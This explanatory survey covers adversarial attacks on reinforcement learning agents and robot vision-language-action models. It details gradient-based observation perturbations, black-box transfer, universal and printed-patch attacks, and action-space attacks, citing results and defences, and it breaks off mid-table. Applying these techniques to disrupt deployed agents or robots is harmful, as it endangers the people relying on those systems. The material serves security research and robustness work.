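# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents, from single policies to cooperative teams

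## Reinforcement learning agents and what an attacker can change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers have used the method to train programs that play video games and Go, control robots and steer cars. In most such systems today, a neural network turns the agent's observations into actions. A small change to a neural network's input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change its output completely. An adversarial attack exploits this well-known weakness. Researchers were already using altered inputs to evade other machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, in 2004 and 2005. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, date the first attacks on trained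 reinforcement learning agents to 2017.

### States, rewards and policies

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses it loses the point. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states (in Pong, where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving);
- a set of actions (move the paddle up, move it down, leave it);
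- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, whatever happened earlier;
- a reward for each step (+1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, otherwise 0);
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The agent usually receives an observation rather than direct access to the state. In Pong, the observation is the picture on the screen. A single picture does not show which way the ball is travelling, so agents for such games are usually given the last four pictures. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) did this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, shrinking each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels with a brightness from 0 to 1, so each observation contained 28,224 numbers. The policy is the rule that turns those numbers into an action, or into a probability for each action.

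Training aims at a policy with a high return, the total reward from the current step $t$ onwards, with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 50 steps from now adds about 0.6 to the return. Experimenters often report returns without the discount. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so its undiscounted return lies between −21 and 21.

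The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. If the ball is dropping towards the bottom corner and the paddle is just above it, "down" has a much higher Q-value than "up". If the ball has just left the paddle and is heading for the opponent, the two Q-values are nearly equal. The gap between them is how much expected return the agent loses by choosing the worse action at that moment, which is useful for an attacker to know.

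A few training algorithms recur throughout the experiments. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the Q-value of every action under the best possible policy, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) runs many copies of the task at once. It learns a policy that gives each action a probability, and it learns to estimate the expected return from each state, which helps to judge the policy's actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also learns a policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. PPO is a simpler successor to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which appears in the earlier experiments.

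Two test environments also recur. The Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari 2600 games such as Pong, and the agent receives images and chooses from a few joystick moves. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent controls jointed bodies, such as a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker. The agent typically receives lists of joint positions and speeds, and it sets the force at each joint using continuous numbers. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 works on attacks in its summary table, and about half of them used Atari games, MuJoCo or both. There is much less evidence from real machines. Demontis and colleagues found that researchers had tried most attacks on driving agents only in simulators, without the sensor noise, delays and weather of a real road.

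### From image classifiers to agents

Researchers worked out most of the basic techniques on image classifiers. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define an adversarial example for a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ as the closest image $x'$ that changes the classifier's output:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

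In practice, attackers often instead set a limit on the size of the change and look for the most harmful change within that limit.

A reinforcement learning agent's mistake can affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's error on one image doesn't affect the next image. In Pong, successive observations are almost identical, and each depends on what the agent has just done. If the agent moves its paddle up by mistake, the paddle is still too high several frames later, even if the attacker has stopped. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on training agents against attacks, describes perturbations as compounding along the agent's path for this reason. Wu and colleagues add that the damage may take many steps to appear, which makes an attack harder to design and evaluate. However, Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects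 the future only if it changes the action at that step. If the policy would have moved the paddle down and still does, the game continues as before.

An agent's actions also have no correct labels. An attacker can check a classifier's output against the label on a photograph of a cat, but nobody labels the right action for each frame of Pong. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained policy plays well and treated its highest-ranked action as the correct one. This is a reasonable substitute for a label, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad, when some mistakes in Pong are clearly worse than others.

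An attack on an agent is therefore judged by how much return the victim loses. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) distinguishes an attack on a classifier, which needs one input with a wrong output, from an attack on an agent, which needs a rule for producing perturbations that minimize the victim's discounted sum of rewards. An attack that changes the action on half of all frames fails by this measure if the victim loses no points, while changing the action on three frames just before the ball arrives may be enough to lose the point.

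### The attacker's four choices

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can do. Four choices are enough to describe most attacks on agents: what to change, when, with what knowledge, and within what budget.

An attacker can change what an agent observes, the action it takes, or the behaviour of another agent in its environment. In a game like Pong, a perturbed observation changes the picture the policy receives but not the ball's position. With a perturbed action, the policy outputs "down" but the paddle receives "stay". Schott and colleagues note that both are easy to implement in any environment, since the experimenter only has to edit a list of numbers passed between two functions. This is true in simulators, but a real attacker may have no such access. *Adversarial Policies*, a 2019 paper on simulated humanoid robots, starts from the premise that attackers usually cannot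 edit another agent's observations but may be able to enter the same environment and behave in a way that the victim handles badly.

An attacker can also use physical objects. Demontis and colleagues describe attacks that use paint on the road against driving agents and printed stickers against a grasping robot. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) limits the attacker to changes that stay fixed and could have arisen in the original environment, partly because such changes are harder to spot.

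**When the attack takes place.** An attacker with access to training can poison it by altering the rewards or experience from which the agent learns. The aim is for the agent to learn a bad policy, or one that misbehaves only when a trigger appears. From here on, "attack" means an attack on a trained policy in use, whose parameters the attacker does not change.

**What the attacker knows.** In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's network parameters and can calculate how each input number affects the output. Demontis and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in practice but defend it as a way to find the worst case. That defence depends on how good the attack method is, because a weak attack with full access can still miss most of the damage a better one would do.

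Black-box attackers don't know the victim's parameters, but they vary widely in what else they know. Those of Huang and colleagues could use the victim's training environment. In one version they also knew the training algorithm and the network's architecture, and lacked only the random starting values; in the other they did not know the algorithm either. Both versions relied on transfer, in which the attacker computes perturbations against a substitute policy trained for the same task and hopes they also work on the victim. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, notes that learning a substitute requires at least a record of the victim's observations and the actions that followed. An attacker who can only tamper with a sensor may not have such a record. Some surveys add a "grey-box" category for partial knowledge, such as access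 to states and rewards but not the training algorithm.

Without a limit, the attack is trivial because the attacker can blind the agent by replacing the whole picture. Most work on observations therefore limits the size of the perturbation to some number $\epsilon$ (epsilon), called the budget. There are several ways to measure size. If an attacker changes the observation (0.5, 0.7, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), the perturbation is (0.1, −0.2, 0.2).

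- The infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.2.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, again ignoring signs: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04, which is 0.3.

The choice of norm determines what kind of attack is possible. The perturbation (0, 0.5, 0) has the same L1 norm, 0.5, but its infinity norm is 0.5 instead of 0.2. An infinity-norm budget allows a small change to every number in the observation, while an L1 budget allows the attacker to concentrate the whole change on a few numbers.

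To compare the norms fairly, Huang and colleagues scaled the limits to the number of inputs $d$, allowing $\epsilon$ for the infinity norm, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ for L2 and $\epsilon d$ for L1. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ on their Atari observations, the infinity norm lets every pixel change by a thousandth of the brightness range, about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image. Saving the picture in that format would erase the attack, so the attacker has to write directly into the network's input. The L1 limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one of their Pong examples, the L1 attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

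A budget can also limit how many steps the attacker may attack or, in a team, how many agents. A change can go unnoticed even if its norm is not small. For example, a printed sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, but a passer-by who sees it may not find it suspicious.

### How recent surveys classify attacks

Current surveys divide the subject mainly by what the attacker changes, but they define the categories differently. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed work from 2021 to 2025, use four classes: attacks on the state space (which includes observations), the action space, the reward function and the model. Demontis and colleagues, whose survey reached 86 studies in its September 2025 revision, record each attack's timing, the component changed, and the attacker's knowledge and goal. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) covers only attacks on trained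 policies and has separate classes for attacks on messages between agents.

| What the attacker changes | Wu and colleagues | Demontis and colleagues | Standen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | State space | Observation or state | Observation perturbation |
| Action | Action space | Action | Action perturbation |
| Another agent's behaviour | No class of its own | Mostly environment | Natural adversarial examples |
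| Messages between agents | No class of its own | No class of its own | Communication perturbation; malicious communications |
| Reward | Reward function | Reward, during training | Outside the survey |

Rewards mostly stop being a target once training is over, because a finished policy no longer uses them. Wu and colleagues define the "model" class as interference with a network's structure or weights, but the works they discuss under that heading copy the victim's policy and leave the original unchanged.

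Schott and colleagues divide attacks differently, by whether they change the observations or the dynamics of the decision process. A perturbed action counts as a change to the dynamics because, from the agent's side, pressing "down" no longer has its usual effect. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on black-box attacks, puts inserted actions in a separate category and adds another for attacks made through another agent.

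Attackers also have different goals. In most of the attacks on trained policies that Demontis and colleagues list, the attacker tries to minimise the agent's return. In a smaller number, the attacker tries to steer the agent into a particular state, such as a dead-end road. Standen and colleagues also include attacks meant only to change the agent's behaviour in some way, and targeted attacks, which are meant to make it take one particular action.

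These tables are not always reliable. Wu and colleagues list a well-known pair of action attacks by Lee and colleagues as black-box attacks on training, but they are white-box attacks on trained policies, as Standen and colleagues correctly list them. The surveys do agree that most research has studied attacks that change what a single agent observes. Only about a dozen of the more than 50 entries in the main attack table of Demontis and colleagues involve several learning agents. Work on action attacks is even scarcer, with five papers among the 57 that Standen and colleagues analysed.

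## Perturbing a single observation

The simplest attack on an agent perturbs one observation at a time. At each step, the attacker computes a small change to the current observation and adds it before the policy acts, without planning for later steps. Most such attacks build on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) developed for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They derived it from a linear function, for which the best attack is easy to compute exactly.

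### The fast gradient sign method

A linear function multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = w^\top x = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

A perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by $w^\top \eta$. If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every input that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$:

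$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$$

The output then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

Suppose a Pong policy computes one linear score for "up" and another for "down" and takes the action with the higher score. The gap between the scores is also linear, and its weights are the differences between the two sets of weights. The observation has 28,224 inputs. If every weight difference has size 0.01 and the attacker can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ = 0.001, the attacker can shift the gap by up to 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224, or about 0.28. That is enough to make a policy that preferred "down" by 0.2 move the paddle up.

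Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each input goes up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.001 × 0.01 × √28,224, or about 0.0017. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √n, where n is the number of inputs. That factor is 168 here, but it would be 2 for an observation of four numbers.

A neural network is not linear, but an attacker can approximate it by a linear function near the current input. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the correct output is $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss changes with each input, so it takes the place of the weights:

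$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The attacker can compute this gradient in one backward pass through the network, the same procedure developers use in training. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the formula gives the worst possible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

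They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. A later test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this explanation. It found that an input and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM still works well on deep networks, but the linear formula can't predict how much damage a given $\epsilon$ will do, so that has to be measured by experiment.

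### The first attacks on policies

Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to policies in 2017. With the policy's own preferred action $a^*$ standing in for the correct label, the loss is

$$J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

Raising this loss makes $a^*$ less likely.

The formula works directly for A3C and TRPO, whose policies give each action a probability. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the picture almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero for nearly all inputs and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

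$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

For example, Q-values of 1.2 and 1.0 become probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

They tested four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game they trained five policies with each of the three algorithms, starting from different random values, and kept up to three of the best. They measured the average return over ten episodes under attack. With an infinity-norm budget of $\epsilon = 0.001$, the return fell by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to infinity-norm attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is based on few policies, however, and some combinations,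 such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one that played well enough to include.

For the same $\epsilon$, the L1 attack did the most damage, partly because of how the budgets scale. In a linear model, the L1 attacker can concentrate its whole budget of $\epsilon d$ on the inputs with the largest weights, while the infinity-norm attacker has to spread it evenly. If 100 of the 28,224 weight differences in the Pong example were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the infinity-norm attack would shift the gap by about 0.29. The L1 attack could shift it by about 2.8 if those pixels had room to change in the right direction.

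Attacks also work with changes large enough for an 8-bit image to store. The infinity-norm result used a change of 0.001, which would not survive in such an image. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) later used $\epsilon = 1/255$, exactly one brightness step. Its attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps and trims the total change back to the budget after each one. Ten steps cut a DQN agent's return from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist.

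### Which change to aim for

Making the preferred action less likely is an untargeted attack, because any other action counts as a success. In Pong, suppose the Q-values are 1.0 for "down", 0.9 for "stay" and −1.0 for "up". The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. The gradient of Huang's loss weights each of the other actions by its probability, so the push towards "stay" is more than six times as strong as the push towards "up". If the attack succeeds, the agent will probably stay where it is and lose only 0.1 of expected return.

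Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, proposed aiming for the worst action instead. The attacker finds the action $a_w$ with the lowest Q-value and changes the observation to reduce

$$J_w = -\log \pi(a_w \mid x)$$

In the example, a successful attack would make the agent move up and lose 2.0 of expected return. This is a targeted attack, and an attacker with other aims can replace $a_w$ with any other action. But the attacker now has to close a gap of 2.0 between two Q-values instead of 0.1, so a budget large enough to turn "down" into "stay" may be far too small to produce "up".

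Pattanaik and colleagues prove that minimising $J_w$ maximises the probability of the worst action. This follows directly from the formula, but a gradient step may not reach the minimum. Their attack therefore tries several random step lengths along the gradient, finds the action the agent would take in each case, and keeps the observation whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. They also tested a version that replaces the gradient steps with random noise and selects the observation in the same way.

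On two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-pole) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), the gradient version did the most damage to a variant of DQN. The random version came second, and both beat the attack of Huang and colleagues. The two stronger attacks also had the check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new objective. Random search is also easy on these tasks because an observation contains only four numbers in Cart-pole and two in Mountain Car, so following the gradient has little advantage over guessing.

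The attack also needs accurate Q-values. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought the agent's estimates close to the true values. If the estimates are wrong, the attacker may induce a harmless action. Even accurate Q-values give the expected return only if the policy acts undisturbed from the next step on, so the action with the lowest Q-value isn't necessarily the most damaging when the attack continues.

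**Continuous actions.** A robot that sets forces at its joints has no short list of actions to rank. The attacker can instead use a critic, a second network that estimates Q-values during training, to search for a false observation $\hat{s}$ that minimises $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$, the value in the true state $s$ of the action the policy chooses when it sees $\hat{s}$. Pattanaik and colleagues minimised $Q(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s}))$, the value the action would have if the false observation were true. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this mistake and found that the corrected version works better.

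Many agents have no such critic. PPO and TRPO usually learn only $V(s)$, the expected return from a state. An attacker who minimises $V(\hat{s})$ finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, but the policy may still respond with a good action. For example, a walking robot that wrongly observes a slight tilt may make a small correction and walk on.

Zhang and colleagues proposed an objective that needs no value estimates at all. Their maximal action difference attack looks for the observation, within the budget, that changes the policy's action distribution the most. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For policies that add random noise of a fixed spread $\Sigma$ to a mean action $\mu(s)$, the attacker maximises

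$$(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s}))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s}))$$

This requires only the policy network. Plain FGSM can't optimise the expression, because its minimum is zero at the true observation, where its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to a series of gradient steps, which moves the search away from its starting point.

They justify the objective with a theorem that bounds the return any attack can take away by a constant times the largest possible change in the action distribution. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the discounted return must lie between −100 and 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can change the action probabilities by no more than about one percentage point. The theorem also doesn't imply that a large change in the action causes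 a large loss, since at some moments the choice of action hardly matters.

In experiments on three simulated robots, the results depended heavily on the objective. Each figure is the average return of a PPO agent over 50 episodes.

| Robot and budget | No attack | Random noise | Minimise $V(\hat{s})$ | Maximal action difference | Minimise a newly trained Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
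| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

The maximal action difference attack ruined the Humanoid agent but barely hurt the Walker2d agent, where it did no better than random noise. An evaluator who tried only the first three attacks on Walker2d would have called the agent robust. For the attack in the last column, the attacker observed the finished policy and trained a new Q-function for it, adding a term to the training loss to keep small changes in the action from sharply changing the estimates. This attack cut the Walker2d agent's return by four fifths, so good value estimates are useful to an attacker who has the resources to train them.

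### Attacking without the victim's parameters

All of these attacks need gradients from the victim's network. An attacker who can't get them has three main options: use gradients from a similar policy, copy the victim, or estimate the gradients by querying it.

Huang and colleagues tested the first option, transfer. White-box attacks were the most effective, followed by transfer between policies trained with the same algorithm, then transfer between algorithms. Transfer between algorithms still reduced returns substantially in most games, especially at larger values of $\epsilon$. With the L1 norm, it was nearly as effective as a white-box attack for most combinations of game and algorithm. This may be because L1 attacks can add a meaningful object to the image, such as the false ball in Pong. Any policy that has learned to follow the ball may be misled by it, regardless of the training algorithm.

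Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried the other two. To copy the victim, they recorded its observations and Q-values, then trained a new network to predict the Q-values from the observations. In the driving simulator TORCS, FGSM perturbations computed on this copy hurt the victim more than perturbations from an independently trained policy. The copy's advantage is that it learns the victim's particular behavior, including its mistakes. But the attacker needs the victim's Q-value for every action, and someone watching a car drive sees only the action it takes.

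An attacker can estimate the gradient without a second network by raising and lowering one pixel at a time and recording how the victim's output changes. This takes 14,112 queries for an image of 84 by 84 pixels. Xiao and colleagues reduced this to about 1,200 to 6,000 queries by starting with random pixels and then searching near those with large effects. Their version did similar damage but was still too slow to use while the agent was acting. They also allowed perturbation budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 in TORCS, 50 to 100 times the $\epsilon$ at which Huang and colleagues had already halved many Atari returns, so the two sets of results don't show whether driving agents are harder or easier to attack than Atari agents.

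### One perturbation for every observation

Successive observations look alike, so an attacker may not need a new perturbation for each. Xiao and colleagues averaged the gradients over the first frames of an episode, computed a single perturbation from the average, and added it to every later frame. Ten frames were enough for a strong attack in Pong, but in TORCS ten gave a poor perturbation and 60 a reasonably good one. Frames on which the victim's Q-values differed most from each other gave better perturbations than frames on which they were nearly equal. A fixed pattern of random noise had little effect.

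*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed why two existing attacks are hard to use while a game is running. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, which leaves an attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame. FGSM takes only one or two milliseconds, but it changes all four frames of the policy's input at once. By the time the attacker has seen the newest frame, the agent has already stored the other three in its memory, so the attacker would have to rewrite that memory. The method of Xiao and colleagues avoids this, but its calculation took five to seven seconds in Pong, during which the game would have to stop.

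Tekgul and colleagues compute the perturbation before the game starts. Their attacker has white-box access and records one episode, keeping only the observations on which the choice of action matters more than average. The attacker goes through these in turn, and whenever the current perturbation doesn't change the victim's action, adds the smallest extra change that does and trims the total back to the budget. The attacker stops once the perturbation changes the action on 95% of the observations. Computing the perturbation for a DQN agent in Pong took 36 seconds, or 138 seconds for a version that puts the same pattern on every frame. Adding the finished pattern to a new frame takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

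They tested the attacks on DQN, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C) in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. When $\epsilon$ was at least 0.004, the better of their two versions cut the return by more than half in every case. At 0.01, every attack except random noise completely destroyed the agents' performance, apart from the PPO agent's in Freeway. FGSM, which adapts to each observation, remained the strongest attack at small budgets. An attacker who can't rewrite the agent's memory therefore gives up some strength but can still easily defeat the agent. A Pong agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to resist perturbations kept its perfect score of 21 at 0.01 but lost nearly every point at 0.02.

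Atari suits a fixed perturbation because one episode looks much like the next. Tekgul and colleagues checked this with a set of unrelated photographs, where a perturbation from averaged gradients changed an image classifier's answer only 30% of the time, compared with a published figure of 78% for the kind of search they used themselves. On simulated walking robots, their attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to work well. They attribute this to having to target PPO's value estimate, which gives little information about which action the policy will choose.

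### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Newer and much larger policies have the same weakness. Since 2025, most new work on perturbed observations has studied vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which can already describe pictures, and fine-tune it on recorded robot demonstrations. Some then add reinforcement learning, but most of the models under attack learned by imitation. Either way, the attacker's target is a neural network that turns observations into actions. Most experiments test OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks, and report the share of tasks the robot completes.

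*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to FGSM. The attacker has the parameters of OpenVLA's vision encoder, which turns the image into features for the language model, but not those of the rest of the model. At every step, the attacker uses PGD to make the perturbed image's features as different as possible from the original's, without considering the robot's actions. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks without an attack and 25% with random noise of up to 4/255 per pixel. Within the same budget, four gradient steps raised the failure rate to 91%, and six raised it to 100%. With a budget of 2/255 and two steps, the failure rate was 39%. Each gradient step takes about 0.06 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so six steps delay every image by about a third of a second, which is acceptable in a simulator but may be too slow for attacking a moving robot.

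Most other attacks use a patch, a small printed or pasted image within the camera's view. The attacker limits the patch's area but not its pixel values. A patch is a universal perturbation that someone could put on a table, and the main question is whether it works on a model the attacker has never had access to.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a patch using one OpenVLA model and tested it on others. On a faster variant that its developers had fine-tuned on all four groups of tasks, the patch reduced success from 98% to 6%, while patches from earlier methods left it between 41% and 69%. On variants fine-tuned separately for each group, the new patch reduced success from 97% to 44%. When they computed the patch on a model trained with real-robot data instead of simulated data, success was 40% on the faster variant and 62% on the separately fine-tuned ones.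 All these models derive from OpenVLA. Lu and colleagues describe π0, a robot policy with a different base model and training method, as the hardest case for transfer.

In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker even less access, limiting it to the public vision-language model from which the developers built the robot policy. Patches made this way substantially reduced the success of OpenVLA and UniVLA, which share such an ancestor, but had almost no effect on π0.5, a successor to π0. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have changed the inherited features too much, or that π0.5 may smooth the disturbance away by refining its movements over several rounds.

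The second explanation is uncertain. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers 13 tasks, reports that repeated refinement gave the robot policy RDT no inherent protection, and that π0 lost even more of its performance. Success rates dropped by up to 70% on individual tasks, and dropped most on tasks that required precision. Refinement may weaken patches transferred from another model but not stop attacks made in other ways.

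Pang and colleagues also ran a control that patch experiments need. A patch of random noise covering 5% of the image reduced OpenVLA's average success from 69% to 49%, and a plain grey patch did the same. Hiding part of the scene thus lowers success by about 20 percentage points, and only the drop beyond that can be attributed to the pattern. The 92-point drop that Lu and colleagues measured is far too large to be explained this way, especially as they placed their patches where they wouldn't cover any objects. Without such a control, a drop of 20 or 30 points would be weak evidence that the pattern itself had an effect.

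Some attackers want to do more than make the robot fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches meant to make the robot perform a movement of the attacker's choice whenever the patch is visible. The attacker either has the victim's gradients or sees only the movements it outputs for images and instructions the attacker chooses. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) distinguishes this aim from making the robot mishandle a chosen object. The second aim doesn't specify how the robot fails, so it is easier to define for robots whose movements work differently.

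Evidence from physical robots is still scarce, but *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some. As in Xiao and colleagues' work, the attacker saw only the beginning of an episode, and the patch then stayed fixed for all later frames. The patch significantly reduced task success both in simulation and on real robots.

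Defenders have made some progress too. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented a new patch attack and a defence that reduced the damage from it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a detector that compares the camera image with the position measured by the robot's own sensors, and a system that intervenes when the two disagree. Under three existing patch attacks, including that of Lu and colleagues, OpenVLA completed 0% to 7% of its tasks without the defence and 42% to 73% with it. None of the three attacks was built to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew about it could try to design a patch that keeps the two signals consistent.

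## Perturbing actions

An attacker can also leave the observations alone and change the agent's actions. The victim then sees the true state and chooses well, but the attacker alters the command on its way to the environment. If a policy outputs a force of 0.5 for a motor and the attacker adds −0.6, the motor receives −0.1 and turns the wrong way. In general, the policy outputs $a_t$ and the environment receives

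$$\tilde{a}_t = a_t + \delta_t \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \delta_t \rVert \le b$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation and $b$ is the budget for one step.

These attacks matter mainly for physical systems, in which commands travel by wire or network to motors, valves and other actuators. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) cites control engineering research that found an attack can go undetected if it changes the commands more often than the sensors take readings. Ordinary faults have similar effects. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) lists actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure.

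Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that attacking actions has a disadvantage, because the policy can respond to the effects. If a perturbed command tips a robot to the left, the next observation shows the tilt, and a good policy makes it lean to the right. The attacker therefore has to do damage faster than the policy can correct it, whereas an attacker who controls the observations can keep hiding the tilt.

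### The myopic attack

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed two white-box attacks on continuous actions. They tested them mainly on Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. The policy outputs two commands between −1 and 1. One controls the vertical thruster, which is off at values up to 0 and runs at 50% to 100% power above 0. The other fires the left thruster below −0.5 and the right one above 0.5.

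The attacker would like to minimise the reward the agent collects from now on, but has no formula for it. Lee and colleagues use a stand-in taken from the victim's network. For an agent that learns Q-values, the stand-in is the Q-value of the action. For a PPO agent, it is the probability density that the policy gives to the action, on the assumption that a trained policy prefers actions with high returns. At each step, the myopic attack works as follows:

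1. Compute the gradient of the stand-in with respect to the action.
2. Move the action one or more steps in the direction that lowers the stand-in.
3. Subtract the original action to get the unrestricted perturbation.
4. Shrink this perturbation to the budget $b$ and add it to the original action.

The norm determines how the attacker divides the budget between the commands. Suppose the unrestricted perturbation is (−0.8, 0.3) and the budget $b$ is 0.6. With the L2 norm, the attacker scales both numbers down by the same factor, to about (−0.56, 0.21). With the L1 norm, the attacker reduces both magnitudes by the same amount until they sum to 0.6, which gives (−0.55, 0.05). The L1 attack therefore tends to concentrate on one actuator.

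The stand-in for PPO is crude because the density is a symmetric bell curve around the policy's most likely action. Too much thrust therefore looks as bad as too little by the same amount, even if one wastes fuel and the other crashes the lander.

### The look-ahead attack

The myopic attack has the same budget at every step, whether or not the step matters. In the look-ahead attack, the attacker has one budget $B$ for the next $H$ steps and plans how to spend it. The attacker needs a copy of the victim and a copy of the simulator in the same state, and then does the following:

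1. Run the copies forward to the end of the $H$ steps and compute an unrestricted perturbation for each step.
2. Shrink the list of perturbation sizes until it fits within $B$, which gives each step its own budget.
3. Shrink each perturbation to its step's budget, but apply only the first one to the real victim.
4. Subtract the amount spent from $B$, reduce $H$ by one and plan again from the new state.

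When $H$ reaches zero, the attacker starts again with a full budget. Replanning matters because the real victim soon diverges from the simulated path. In the published pseudocode, the simulated victim takes its unperturbed actions, so each plan does not account for the effects of its own perturbations.

With $B = 5$ and $H = 5$, the matching myopic attack spends $B/H = 1$ at every step. Suppose the unrestricted perturbations have sizes 1, 1, 4, 3 and 1, and that replanning doesn't change them. The look-ahead attacker can shrink this list with the L1 or the L2 norm, and the amounts actually spent are then:

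| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
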